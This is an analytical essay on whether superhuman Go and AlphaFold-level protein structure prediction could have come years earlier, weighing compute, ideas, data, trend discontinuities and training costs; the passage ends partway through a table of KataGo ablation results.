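# Could superhuman Go or protein structure prediction have come years earlier with sustained investment?

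## The two results and what it would mean for them to have come earlier

In March 2016 the computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the history of the board game Go, by four games to one. In 2020 another program, AlphaFold 2, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. Both programs came from DeepMind, an AI company that started in London in 2010 and became part of Google in 2014. Programmers had been working on Go since 1968, and biologists had been trying to compute protein shapes for about fifty years. DeepMind worked on Go for about two years before the Lee match and on proteins for about four years before the 2020 test.

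One explanation for how quickly DeepMind, a rich newcomer, got so far is that the field had been short of money, and that somebody could have bought the same result in, say, 2008. Another is that DeepMind arrived just as the necessary hardware, ideas and data became available, in which case most of any extra money spent in 2008 would have been wasted. Both explanations can be partly true, and how much each one explains may differ between Go and protein structure prediction.

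### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. Ranks rise from 30 kyu, for a beginner, through the amateur dan grades to 9 dan professional. A weaker player can take a handicap of extra stones placed on the board before play begins.

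IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the same approach did not work for Go, partly because Go has far more possible sequences of moves and partly because its positions are harder to evaluate. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual figures: a chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, while Go offers about 250 and lasts about 150. That makes roughly $10^{123}$ possible sequences in chess and $10^{360}$ in Go, both too many for any machine to search. A chess program therefore searches some way ahead and estimates who is winning, and counting the pieces is enough for a decent estimate. Nobody had an equivalent for Go, where the worth of a stone depends on whether the group around it will survive, which may stay unclear for dozens of moves.

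Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006, partly overcame this. The program builds a tree of possible continuations, plays quick trial games from positions in the tree, and spends more trials on the moves that look promising. With MCTS, programs reached strong amateur level. By 2013 the best of them had beaten 9-dan professionals, but only with a head start of four stones.

### Protein structure prediction

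A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the company's announcement of its result, reports about 180 million known protein sequences but only around 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures.

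Structure prediction means computing a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence. It is a different problem from simulating how the chain folds, though newspapers call both "protein folding". In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen argued that the sequence should, in theory, fully determine the shape. But Cyrus Levinthal had estimated in 1969 that a typical protein has $10^{300}$ possible conformations, far too many to try one by one.

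*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes two routes to predicting a protein's structure. One used physics to model the forces between atoms and look for the stable arrangement. Even for moderate-sized proteins, this needed too much computation and more accurate physics than anyone had. The other used evolution. Researchers line up related protein sequences from many organisms, position by position, in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). If two positions touch in the folded shape, a mutation at one often goes along with a compensating mutation at the other, and this co-evolution is a hint about which parts of the chain lie close together.

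The field also had an unusually good test of its methods. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of CASP have released protein sequences whose structures experimenters have only just determined, or are still determining, and have not published. Around a hundred teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Another score, lDDT, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between neighbouring atoms, so it can be high even when the overall arrangement is wrong. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, gives a rough guide to GDT_TS: random guesses score about 20, predictions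 with the right gross shape about 50, and those with an accurate overall shape about 70, while scores exceed 90 only when the small details are also right.

### The four systems

**AlphaGo** put neural networks inside MCTS. A policy network narrowed the search by predicting good moves, and a value network predicted the likely winner of a position, supplying the estimate that Go programs had lacked. DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games, then improved it by self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AlphaGo* dates the start of the project to 2014. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without handicap. The Lee match followed in March 2016. A stronger version,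 Master, won 60 online games against top players around the start of 2017, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, learned without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of self-play the system beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, and that after 40 days it was stronger than Master. Developers evidently did not have to wait for an archive of human games to reach superhuman Go, provided they had enough computing power to generate millions of artificial ones.

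AlphaFold 1 entered CASP in 2018. Its neural network predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids from a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), and a simple procedure then bent the chain to fit them. In *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020) reported good predictions for 24 of the 43 protein sections with no clear template among known structures, compared with 14 for the next best team. They also conceded that such predictions "only rarely approach the accuracy of experimental structures".

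**AlphaFold 2** was a new design that predicted atomic coordinates directly from aligned sequences. DeepMind submitted its predictions between May and July 2020, and CASP announced the results on 30 November. Its median score was 92.4. Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

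### Where to draw the line

We need to define a result before asking whether it could have come earlier. For Go, the threshold is beating top professionals on the full board without handicap. AlphaGo first met it in March 2016. Its earlier win over Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, doesn't count because he was well short of the top.

There is a case for 2017. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, argues from the matches of that year, and the argument is easiest to follow in Elo, a rating scale on which the gap between two players gives their expected score. For a gap of $d$ points, the stronger player expects to score

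$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so that a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. AlphaGo Zero beat the May 2017 version in 89 games out of 100, which is a lead of about 360 points. If the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, then, AlphaGo Zero was at least as strong as the best human. That is a stricter standard than beating Lee in a match. But a year either way hardly affects the question of whether 2008 was possible.

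For proteins, the threshold is near-experimental accuracy for most single protein chains. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) reports that about two thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions scored above 90, where the remaining differences are about the size of experimental error. AlphaFold 1 does not meet this threshold. The threshold does not cover complexes of several proteins, the different shapes one protein can take, or the process of folding.

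The threshold for success matters more here than it does in Go. After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi expected the field to reach a median score between 70 and 90 by about 2022. AlphaFold 2 came perhaps two years ahead of that forecast if an accurate overall shape is enough, and closer to ten years ahead if the details have to be right.

### Three dates

A learning system needs computation that somebody can afford, the ideas behind its design, and data to learn from. It becomes feasible when the last of these arrives:

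$$t_{\text{feasible}} = \max(t_{\text{compute}},\ t_{\text{ideas}},\ t_{\text{data}})$$

Deferred progress is an advance that is already feasible and lacks only money or organised effort. It is measured by the time between when the advance became feasible and when it was achieved. The last input to become available is the binding constraint, and adding more of the others does not help until then.

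A hypothetical program that identifies birds from recordings of their song appears in 2016. The hardware became affordable in 2006, a large enough archive of recordings existed by 2009, and someone published the last necessary idea in 2011. The program was therefore feasible in 2011, so there were five years of deferred progress. A donor who gave the researchers a supercomputer in 2007 would not have made the program feasible any sooner, because ideas were the binding constraint. From 2006 until 2011 the field had a hardware overhang, meaning that computers were already powerful enough but nobody had found the software. If a different donor had paid for research on methods and the missing idea had been found by 2007, four years earlier, the program would have become feasible only two years earlier, in 2009, because the archive would then have been the binding constraint.

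The real dates are less definite than these because what counts as "affordable" depends on who is paying. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations (such as additions or multiplications), and its speed in FLOP/s. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a system. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. If price-performance doubles every two years, say, a buyer with a hundred times the budget can afford the same training run about 13 years sooner ($2 \times \log_2 100$). A graduate student and a government therefore have very different compute dates. Running the finished system also costs money. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

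Only indispensable ideas count toward the ideas date. An ablation, an experiment that removes one component or part of the data to measure what it contributed, can help identify them. Silver and colleagues switched off AlphaGo's quick trial games and left position-judging entirely to the value network. The program got weaker but still outplayed every rival program, and AlphaGo Zero later did without trial games altogether. So the ideas date for superhuman Go doesn't depend on when good trial games became available. Replications, which are later, independent systems that reach the strength or accuracy of the original, also give some idea of how much of the first team's effort was necessary.

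### Three things money could have bought

"Earlier investment" can mean buying more compute, which in the formula moves only the compute date. In practice, more compute may also help researchers find ideas, because they can try more things. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, thought the ideas behind AlphaFold 1 were simple, but that the team would probably not have found them without the people and computers to test many alternatives quickly.

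Sustained investment can also mean paying more researchers over a decade. That could produce ideas sooner, and data too if some of the money goes to experimental laboratories. AlQuraishi estimated that the academics working on protein structure prediction numbered in the low hundreds, spread over dozens of groups, compared with about ten people at DeepMind. Go, by contrast, had "a handful of researchers". The remark about Go is an aside from a protein scientist rather than a careful count, but if it is even roughly right, a shortage of researchers is much more likely to have held back Go than protein structure prediction.

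Sustained investment can also mean organising one focused team. AlQuraishi's account of the 2018 CASP contest is the best argument for this. Jinbo Xu's group had worked out how to predict distances between amino acids, and Yang Zhang's had the better software for turning predictions into a folded chain. AlQuraishi judged that together they knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold 1. But academic groups kept their methods to themselves until each CASP was over, so they shared them only once every two years. DeepMind's researchers could share ideas every day, and they had professional software engineers, whom academic laboratories mostly lacked.

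If that is right, some of AlphaFold 1 was progress delayed by a lack of organisation. The delay was probably short, though, because Xu's paper on distances came out only weeks before the 2018 results. AlQuraishi was also well informed but not exactly neutral, as a competitor whose own method had done badly that year. For AlphaFold 2, AlQuraishi credited the particular people on the team more than organisation or resources, and guessed that different people at DeepMind would have got a different outcome. If so, funding a similar team would not guarantee the same result.

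### What a funder in 2005 did not know

A funder in 2005 had no way of telling which of the competing approaches would succeed. Most serious Go programs of the time relied on hand-coded human knowledge, MCTS did not appear until 2006, and faster computers had done little to improve existing programs. In protein research, physical simulation was a reasonable approach to fund. A sensible funder would have divided the money among several approaches, and much of it would have gone to ones that did not work.

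AlQuraishi distinguishes engineering problems from scientific ones. In an engineering problem, competent people know what is needed, and success depends on whether they have the resources. In a scientific problem, nobody knows the path, and finding it may take a year or a century. Structure prediction was a scientific problem until AlphaFold 2 showed that a solution existed. AlQuraishi, who worked on structure prediction full time, had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s, and thought they might require physical simulation. Another specialist, writing on the blog Blopig days after the announcement, had chosen the subject for a doctorate assuming the problem would take several more years of work along many lines.

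The team that won in 2020 did not know in advance which approach would work either. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), that after AlphaFold 1 the team "decided to spend time working on structure prediction without evolutionary information". AlphaFold 2 ended up depending heavily on that information. By his account, then, the best-placed group in the world spent part of the two years before its win on a version of the problem that AlphaFold 2 did not solve.

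This limits what a cost estimate can prove. An estimate of the cost of training AlphaGo on a 2010 computer covers only the final, successful run and assumes that the design is already known. A funder in 2010 would also have had to pay for the failures, without knowing how many there would be. The three-date test is a little fairer because it allows only ideas that people had at the time, but it still assumes that somebody would have chosen and combined the right ones.

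Hindsight doesn't show that the pessimists of the time were right, however. Silver and colleagues noted that experts had thought a win over a professional Go player was at least a decade away, and the experts were wrong. Their doubts are much better evidence of the advice a funder would have received than of what was possible. AlQuraishi came to think that protein structure prediction had been, in some ways, easier than the field supposed. If so, the field's estimate of the difficulty may have helped keep funding away.

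## How far each result stood above the earlier trend

One way to measure a jump is to count the years the field would have needed to get there at its previous pace. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 37 technological trends and reports ten events that each delivered more than a century of progress at the earlier pace all at once. For both Go and proteins, the size of the jump depends heavily on which years are used to calculate the previous pace.

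### Go programs before AlphaGo

By 1987, about two decades after the first program, computers played Go better than human beginners, according to Grace's study of the game. The best record of the following years is a series of challenge matches. From 1985 to 2000, the Ing Foundation held an annual tournament for Go programs, and the winner then took a large handicap against strong young players, usually trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan. According to Nick Wedd's list of human–computer games at computer-go.info, Goliath won at 17 stones in 1991, and HandTalk won at 13 stones in 1995 and at 11 in 1997. Progress then stopped, with programs losing all nine games they played at nine stones between 1998 and 2000. The foundation had also offered 40 million Taiwanese dollars, well over a million US dollars, to any program that won a match with no handicap.

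Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimates progress in these matches at a little under one stone a year. The program Zen gained close to one dan a year on KGS, an online Go server, between 2009 and 2013. One amateur dan is worth about one handicap stone, so the two rates agree fairly well.

The early figures are unreliable, though, because a patient opponent could learn and exploit a 1990s program's weaknesses. In 1998 Martin Müller, an amateur 5 dan, gave the program Many Faces of Go 29 stones and still won.

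After MCTS arrived in 2006, programs began to play professionals at handicaps that meant something. These are some of the main games on the full board, from Wedd's list and from *Densei matches*, a page of results from an annual exhibition in Tokyo:

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 | won |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 | won |
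| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 5, then 4 | won both |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | 4 | won |
| March 2013 | Zen | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | 4 | lost |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | 4 | won |
| March 2014 | Zen | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | 4 | lost |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 4 | won |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 3 | lost |
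| March 2016 | Zen | Kobayashi Koichi, 9 dan | 3 | won |

Zen's second win over Takemiya, by 20 points, surprised many people, according to American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012). Zen was running on four linked PCs. But three years later four stones was still about the right handicap against a 9-dan professional, and both of Crazy Stone's wins at that handicap were by only 2.5 points. In November 2015 DolBaram lost to a 7-dan professional at four stones and again at five, and won only at six. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui by then, though DeepMind had not yet announced it. Zen's three-stone win over Kobayashi came about a week after AlphaGo finished beating Lee Sedol without a handicap.

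### AlphaGo's lead in years

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament among AlphaGo and its rivals and gave each program an Elo rating. On their scale one amateur dan is worth roughly 230 points. Crazy Stone rated 1929 and Zen 1888, while AlphaGo, on the cluster that played Fan Hui, with its 176 graphics processors (GPUs), rated 3140. At the long-run pace of one dan a year,

$$\text{years ahead} = \frac{3140 - 1929}{230 \times 1} \approx 5.3$$

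In the same tournament, AlphaGo on a single machine won 77% of the games in which it gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones, which suggests a gap of similar size.

The five-year estimate depends on the assumed pace, however. Between March 2012 and March 2016, the handicap the best ordinary programs needed to beat a 9-dan player fell from four stones to three. At that pace, a quarter of a stone a year, AlphaGo was about twenty years ahead. A handful of exhibition games is too few to make that estimate reliable, but progress does seem to have slowed after 2012.

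Starting from 2011 gives almost the opposite answer, that AlphaGo was slightly late. In that year Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years, in 2015. A rough calculation from Zen's 2012 result gives about the same date. Wedd, in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, counts a four-stone handicap as worth three and a half stones. A program that was level with a 9-dan at four stones in March 2012, and then gained a stone a year, would have been level without a handicap in the autumn of 2015. On this reading, ordinary programs fell below their old trend after 2012 and AlphaGo returned the field to it.

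There are two reasons to think the true jump was somewhat larger than these calculations suggest. First, most of the 9-dans in the exhibition games were veterans (Takemiya was 61), and matching them is easier than beating Lee. Second, the 3140 rating is for the October 2015 version of AlphaGo, which lost two of its five faster, informal games against Fan Hui. The version that beat Lee five months later was stronger.

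The claim that AlphaGo came ten years early, which people often repeat, comes from expert expectations, which varied. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, thought a win over top professionals was about a decade away. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, said in 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

### How much of the lead was hardware

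AlphaGo also had far more computing power than its rivals. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of research proposals from AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress. In the list, the group singles out Go "adjusted for hardware" as a particularly important case to check.

Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argued in a 2016 essay for adjusting the comparison to account for the size of the effort behind AlphaGo. Small teams with modest computers and datasets had produced the earlier trend, so anyone should have expected a large company to beat it. The size of the effort therefore explained some of AlphaGo's apparent suddenness, and Brundage concluded that people should be at least slightly less impressed by the jump.

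We can check the hardware part of this using Silver and colleagues' ratings for AlphaGo on different machines. The last two columns compare each version with Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 processors.

| AlphaGo's hardware | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years at one dan a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2181 | 252 | 1.1 |
| 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2738 | 809 | 3.5 |
| 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2890 | 961 | 4.2 |
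| 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3140 | 1,211 | 5.3 |
| 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3168 | 1,239 | 5.4 |

The first row is the best evidence for Brundage. With one GPU, AlphaGo was only about one dan better than Crazy Stone, which is an ordinary year's progress. (AlphaGo had two seconds a move in this comparison and Crazy Stone had five, so the lead may be a little understated.)

But a second GPU adds 557 points, more than all the hardware in the rows below it combined. If "equal hardware" means a single powerful desktop machine, AlphaGo was one year ahead of the trend with one GPU and nearly four years ahead with several. Large clusters made much less difference. The version on the largest cluster won 53% of its games against the version on 176 GPUs, which is within the margin of error of an even split.

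The older programs also probably couldn't have made full use of AlphaGo's hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* puts the gain for MCTS programs at around 100 Elo points for each doubling of computing power, shrinking as the doublings continue. At that rate, Crazy Stone would have needed twelve doublings, or more than 4,000 times its hardware, to match AlphaGo on the 176-GPU cluster. That cluster had about 38 times as many CPUs as Crazy Stone. This is a little over five doublings, worth perhaps 500 points, less than half of the gap. The GPUs wouldn't have helped a program that had no neural networks to run on them. When Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo without either of its networks on the 48-CPU machine, it rated 1457, well below Crazy Stone.

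When MoGo beat Myungwan Kim in August 2008, it ran on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores. Crazy Stone beat Kaori Aoba that autumn and winter on a PC with eight cores. Adjusted for the handicaps and the professionals' ranks using Wedd's conversion, the results imply that the two programs had about the same strength. Because the programs were different, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, but 400 times the hardware clearly did not put MoGo years ahead.

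After AlphaGo, the amount of hardware needed to play at this level fell quickly. DeepMind (2017) reports that the version that beat Lee used 48 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, and that the stronger 2017 versions used four. These figures exclude the hardware used for training.

So hardware during play explains some of the lead, but probably less than half. Brundage's point about effort is better supported. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* notes that individuals or pairs wrote Zen, Crazy Stone and most of the other well-known programs, and university groups wrote most of the rest. The trend of one dan a year came from teams of that size, so it is poor evidence of what twenty full-time researchers could have done in 2010.

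### The CASP record

For proteins, the closest thing to a rating history is the best entry's score in each CASP on "free modelling" targets, the ones with no useful match among known structures. AlQuraishi plotted these scores in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. They were almost flat for about ten years before CASP10 in 2012. They rose slightly at CASP11 in 2014 as groups began to use co-evolution, but most of the hard targets had too few known relatives for it to work well. The scores rose much more at CASP12 in 2016.

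In 2018, AlphaFold 1 improved on the previous best by about 1.8 times the average gain between CASP10 and CASP12. DeepMind therefore made about 3.6 years of progress in two, which put it a little over a year and a half ahead of the trend. Yang Zhang's group, which placed second, improved by almost exactly the expected amount. AlQuraishi judged that the gain from CASP11 to CASP12, which academics had achieved with little press coverage, was about as large in absolute terms as AlphaFold 1's.

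The result again depends on the years chosen. AlQuraishi wanted readers to take the recent rate with "a mountainful of salt", because it rests on three contests whose targets varied in difficulty. Measured against the decade before 2012, when there was almost no progress, AlphaFold 1 would be an absurdly large number of years ahead. The whole curve also looks less impressive on a stricter version of the score that rewards fine detail, and AlphaFold 1 was still a long way from a solution on that version.

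AlphaFold 2 is harder to place on the same line because its median GDT_TS of 92.4 covers all targets, including easier ones, while AlQuraishi's line shows averages for free modelling only. A comparison with the other entrants in 2020 avoids this problem. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* counts AlphaFold 2 as the best method on 88 of 97 targets, whereas AlphaFold 1 had been best on about a third. On some targets AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90, while the next best method scored around 20, no better than chance. Only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Experimenters had determined two of those five structures by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often applied to proteins without a single well-defined shape. The other three were parts of larger complexes, which AlphaFold 2 was not designed to predict. The organisers also rated that year's targets as harder than those of the previous few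 contests.

### AlQuraishi's forecasts

In 2018 AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend continued, with AlphaFold 1 included, prediction of a protein's overall shape might count as solved in about four years, at an average score of around 85. He added that there was no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas. In 2020 he gave his earlier expectations in more detail:

| What AlQuraishi expected in 2018 | When | What AlphaFold 2 achieved in 2020 |
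|---|---|---|
| Median GDT_TS between 70 and 90 | 2022 | 92.4 |
| Median error of 4 ångströms | 2022 | 1.6 ångströms |
| GDT_TS above 90 for most targets | late 2020s | about two thirds of targets |

(The error here is for the whole chain. The figure of 0.96 ångströms from the AlphaFold 2 paper leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each one.)

Going by the last row, AlphaFold 2 was roughly eight years early. AlQuraishi compared it to the image programs of 2020 turning up at the 2012 ImageNet contest, where deep learning first outdid older methods of image recognition. His forecast of the late 2020s deserves some caution, because he wrote it down only after it had failed. But he was clearly surprised. When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed that the score would be about 80.

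His forecast was fairly accurate for everyone else. The next best group in 2020 was about where he had expected the field to be, on course for an error of around 4 ångströms by 2022. That group had the same public databases as DeepMind and two years to learn from AlphaFold 1. The jump came from something the rest of the field still lacked in 2020, so general growth in data alone is an unlikely explanation. People, computing power, a better design or some mixture of these could still explain it.

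### Computer chess

Chess programs improved without a jump of this kind. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump of ten years or more. The most notable was a four-year jump in 2008, which came partly from the program Rybka 3 and partly from the association's move to faster test computers. Before that, the best programs had steadily gained about 50 Elo points a year for two decades. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), compared with at least 30 for Go.

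AlphaGo's lead of 1,211 points would equal 24 years of progress in chess. Go programs had been gaining about 230 points a year, so in Go the lead equals the five years of progress calculated above, only slightly more than the chess jump of 2008. By the ten-year standard, AlphaGo was a large discontinuity only if the earlier trend is measured over the slow years after 2012.

The Swedish list also makes progress in chess look smoother than it was. It rates programs on standard hardware, so it excludes purpose-built machines like Deep Blue. An equivalent list for Go would have excluded AlphaGo running on clusters, so it is fairer to compare the list with AlphaGo running on one machine, which was between one and four years ahead of the earlier trend.

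### Why a trend line can't identify the cause

Deferred progress would show up as a jump above the trend. If all the ideas and hardware for superhuman Go had existed by 2012, programs would have improved slowly until a rich company funded the work, then improved suddenly. A new idea would produce the same pattern. In Go, money and a new idea arrived at almost the same time. Wedd dates programmers' interest in deep neural networks for Go to late 2014, and large companies were paying for Go research by early 2016 at the latest.

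Zen's progress after AlphaGo is also hard to attribute to a single cause. In August 2016, a version of Zen with no GPU and no value network lost to a 9-dan professional at a two-stone handicap. Later that year, Zen played Cho Chikun without a handicap, on a machine with four GPUs, and won one game of three. By then its programmers could read DeepMind's paper on how AlphaGo worked, and they had the backing of Dwango, a Japanese media company. Zen improved much faster than it had before, but the results alone don't show how much of the improvement came from Dwango's backing and how much came from the paper.

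A smooth trend also doesn't rule out that progress was delayed. If a field is underfunded by about the same amount every year, it can improve steadily while staying several years behind where it could have been. The chess record and Go programs' gain of a dan a year before 2012 are both compatible with this.

The earlier turning points are slightly more informative. Go programs started improving again after 2006 because of MCTS, and co-evolution ended the flat decade at CASP. Small groups did the work in both cases, without a backer like DeepMind, so a new idea was enough to change the trend. These records contain no case where money alone changed it, but hardly anyone had tried before DeepMind. The closest attempt was running MoGo on a supercomputer, which added only hardware, and the program could not make much use of it.

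## What the original training runs cost and how quickly repeats got cheaper

The best-known price for superhuman Go, $35 million, is an estimate for AlphaGo Zero's longest training run. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol took far less computing to train. DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo describes three stages, each on 50 GPUs: the policy network learned from human games for about three weeks and from self-play for a day, and the value network trained for a week. The total is about 35,000 GPU-hours, or four years on one GPU, not counting the generation of self-play games to train the value network. Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who built a strong Go program on a small budget in 2026, gives a similar figure of 40,000 hours in the slides for *AutoGo*.

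### Where the $35 million comes from

DeepMind did not publish the number of machines that generated AlphaGo Zero's games. The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) works it out from the games themselves. In the three-day run the program played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. One machine can make 648,000 moves in three days at that speed, so with an assumed 211 moves per game,

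$$\frac{4.9 \times 10^6 \times 211}{648{,}000} \approx 1{,}595 \text{ machines}$$

At four TPUs per machine, the three-day run works out to 6,380 TPUs. It would have cost about $3 million at the $6.50 an hour that Google charged the public for a TPU in March 2018. The 40-day run played 29 million games with a network twice as deep, which should take twice as long per move, so the same arithmetic gives $35 million.

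Two of the assumptions, the number of TPUs per machine and the rental price, greatly affect the estimate. Another blog post, *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis*, does nearly the same calculation but counts one TPU per machine, and gets about 2,000 TPUs for the three-day run. That would cut the bill by roughly two thirds. The rental price includes Google's profit margin. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, guesses that computing costs Google about a tenth of what it charges customers, which would put the cost of the 40-day run to DeepMind's parent company at about $3 million.

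Carey also gives a figure of $10–30 million, which people sometimes quote as a lower estimate of the same thing. It actually covers the whole project, including the experiments before the final run. It starts from a remark by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that the hardware used to develop AlphaGo Zero cost as much as $35 million, and then allows for other projects sharing that hardware. (The two $35 million figures match by coincidence. One is a rental bill and the other is a purchase price.)

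Carey puts the compute for training AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, while the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel uses $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*. A difference of this size is normal, since Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, allows for a threefold error either way even in the training-compute estimates it labels "confident".

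The three-day run is the relevant one for superhuman play, because it produced a program already far stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol. At Carey's discount, the computing for that run cost Google about $300,000.

### The Go runs compared

The next large run was AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the games and that training for Go lasted 13 days. That is 178 TPU-years. Later writers often give 41 TPU-years, which corresponds to about three days on those machines. After 30 hours, or about 17 TPU-years, AlphaZero had already passed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, so most of the computing went into extending its lead over that version.

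Facebook researchers then rebuilt AlphaZero and released the code. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained the program on 2,000 Nvidia V100 data-centre GPUs for 16 days and judged it superhuman after nine. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and the final version was about 150 Elo points stronger. The developers picked that version from slightly before the end of the run, so training it took about 74 GPU-years.

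Leela Zero, another open copy, ran for years on volunteers' computers. KataGo, by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, took the least computing power to train of the four programs here that learned from scratch after AlphaGo Zero. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that training took 19 days on at most 28 V100 GPUs, a total of 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo slightly outplayed ELF OpenGo, winning 239 of 400 games when both used the same amount of search.

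The dollar figures below use rough rental prices of $6.50 an hour for TPUs and $3–4 an hour for GPUs, except for AutoGo's cost, which Jang reported. The GPU price is inferred from *Post 30*, a blog entry on the cost of protein models, and is for a newer chip than any used in these GPU runs before 2026.

| Program | Date | Hardware | Duration | Chip-years | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2015 | 50 GPUs | 29 days | 4 | $100,000–160,000 |
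| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 2017 | about 6,380 TPUs | 3 days | 52 | $3 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 2017 | unpublished | 40 days | 620 | $35 million |
| AlphaZero | 2018 | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 178 | $10 million |
| ELF OpenGo | 2018 | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 | $2–2.6 million |
| Leela Zero | from 2017 | volunteers' computers | years | 14 or more | – |
| KataGo | 2019 | up to 28 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 | $37,000–49,000 |
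| AutoGo | 2026 | workstation GPUs | – | 0.3 | $3,000 |

A chip-year represents a different amount of computation on each chip, but the figures can still be compared roughly. Silver, Hubert and colleagues say a first-generation TPU runs a network about as fast as Nvidia's Titan V, a GPU of the same generation as the V100. The Leela Zero figure is the least certain because it is inferred from Wu's finding that KataGo learned at least ten times as efficiently. Leela Zero also trained on some games generated with ELF OpenGo's networks, which Wu did not count.

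AlphaGo took less computing to train than any of its successors before KataGo because it started with human games. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo started from random play and had to learn what AlphaGo had learned from those games. So most of the large spending of 2017 and 2018 went toward doing without human data and becoming much stronger than any human. A funder who only wanted to beat Lee Sedol could have skipped both.

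### How KataGo saved a factor of fifty

ELF OpenGo and KataGo trained on the same model of GPU about a year apart, so none of the difference between them came from cheaper chips. Wu removed KataGo's techniques one at a time in shorter training runs of about two days each, and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same strength without each one.

| Technique removed | Training time multiplied by |
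|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 1.65 |
| Global pooling | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 |
| Playout cap randomization | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 1.25 |

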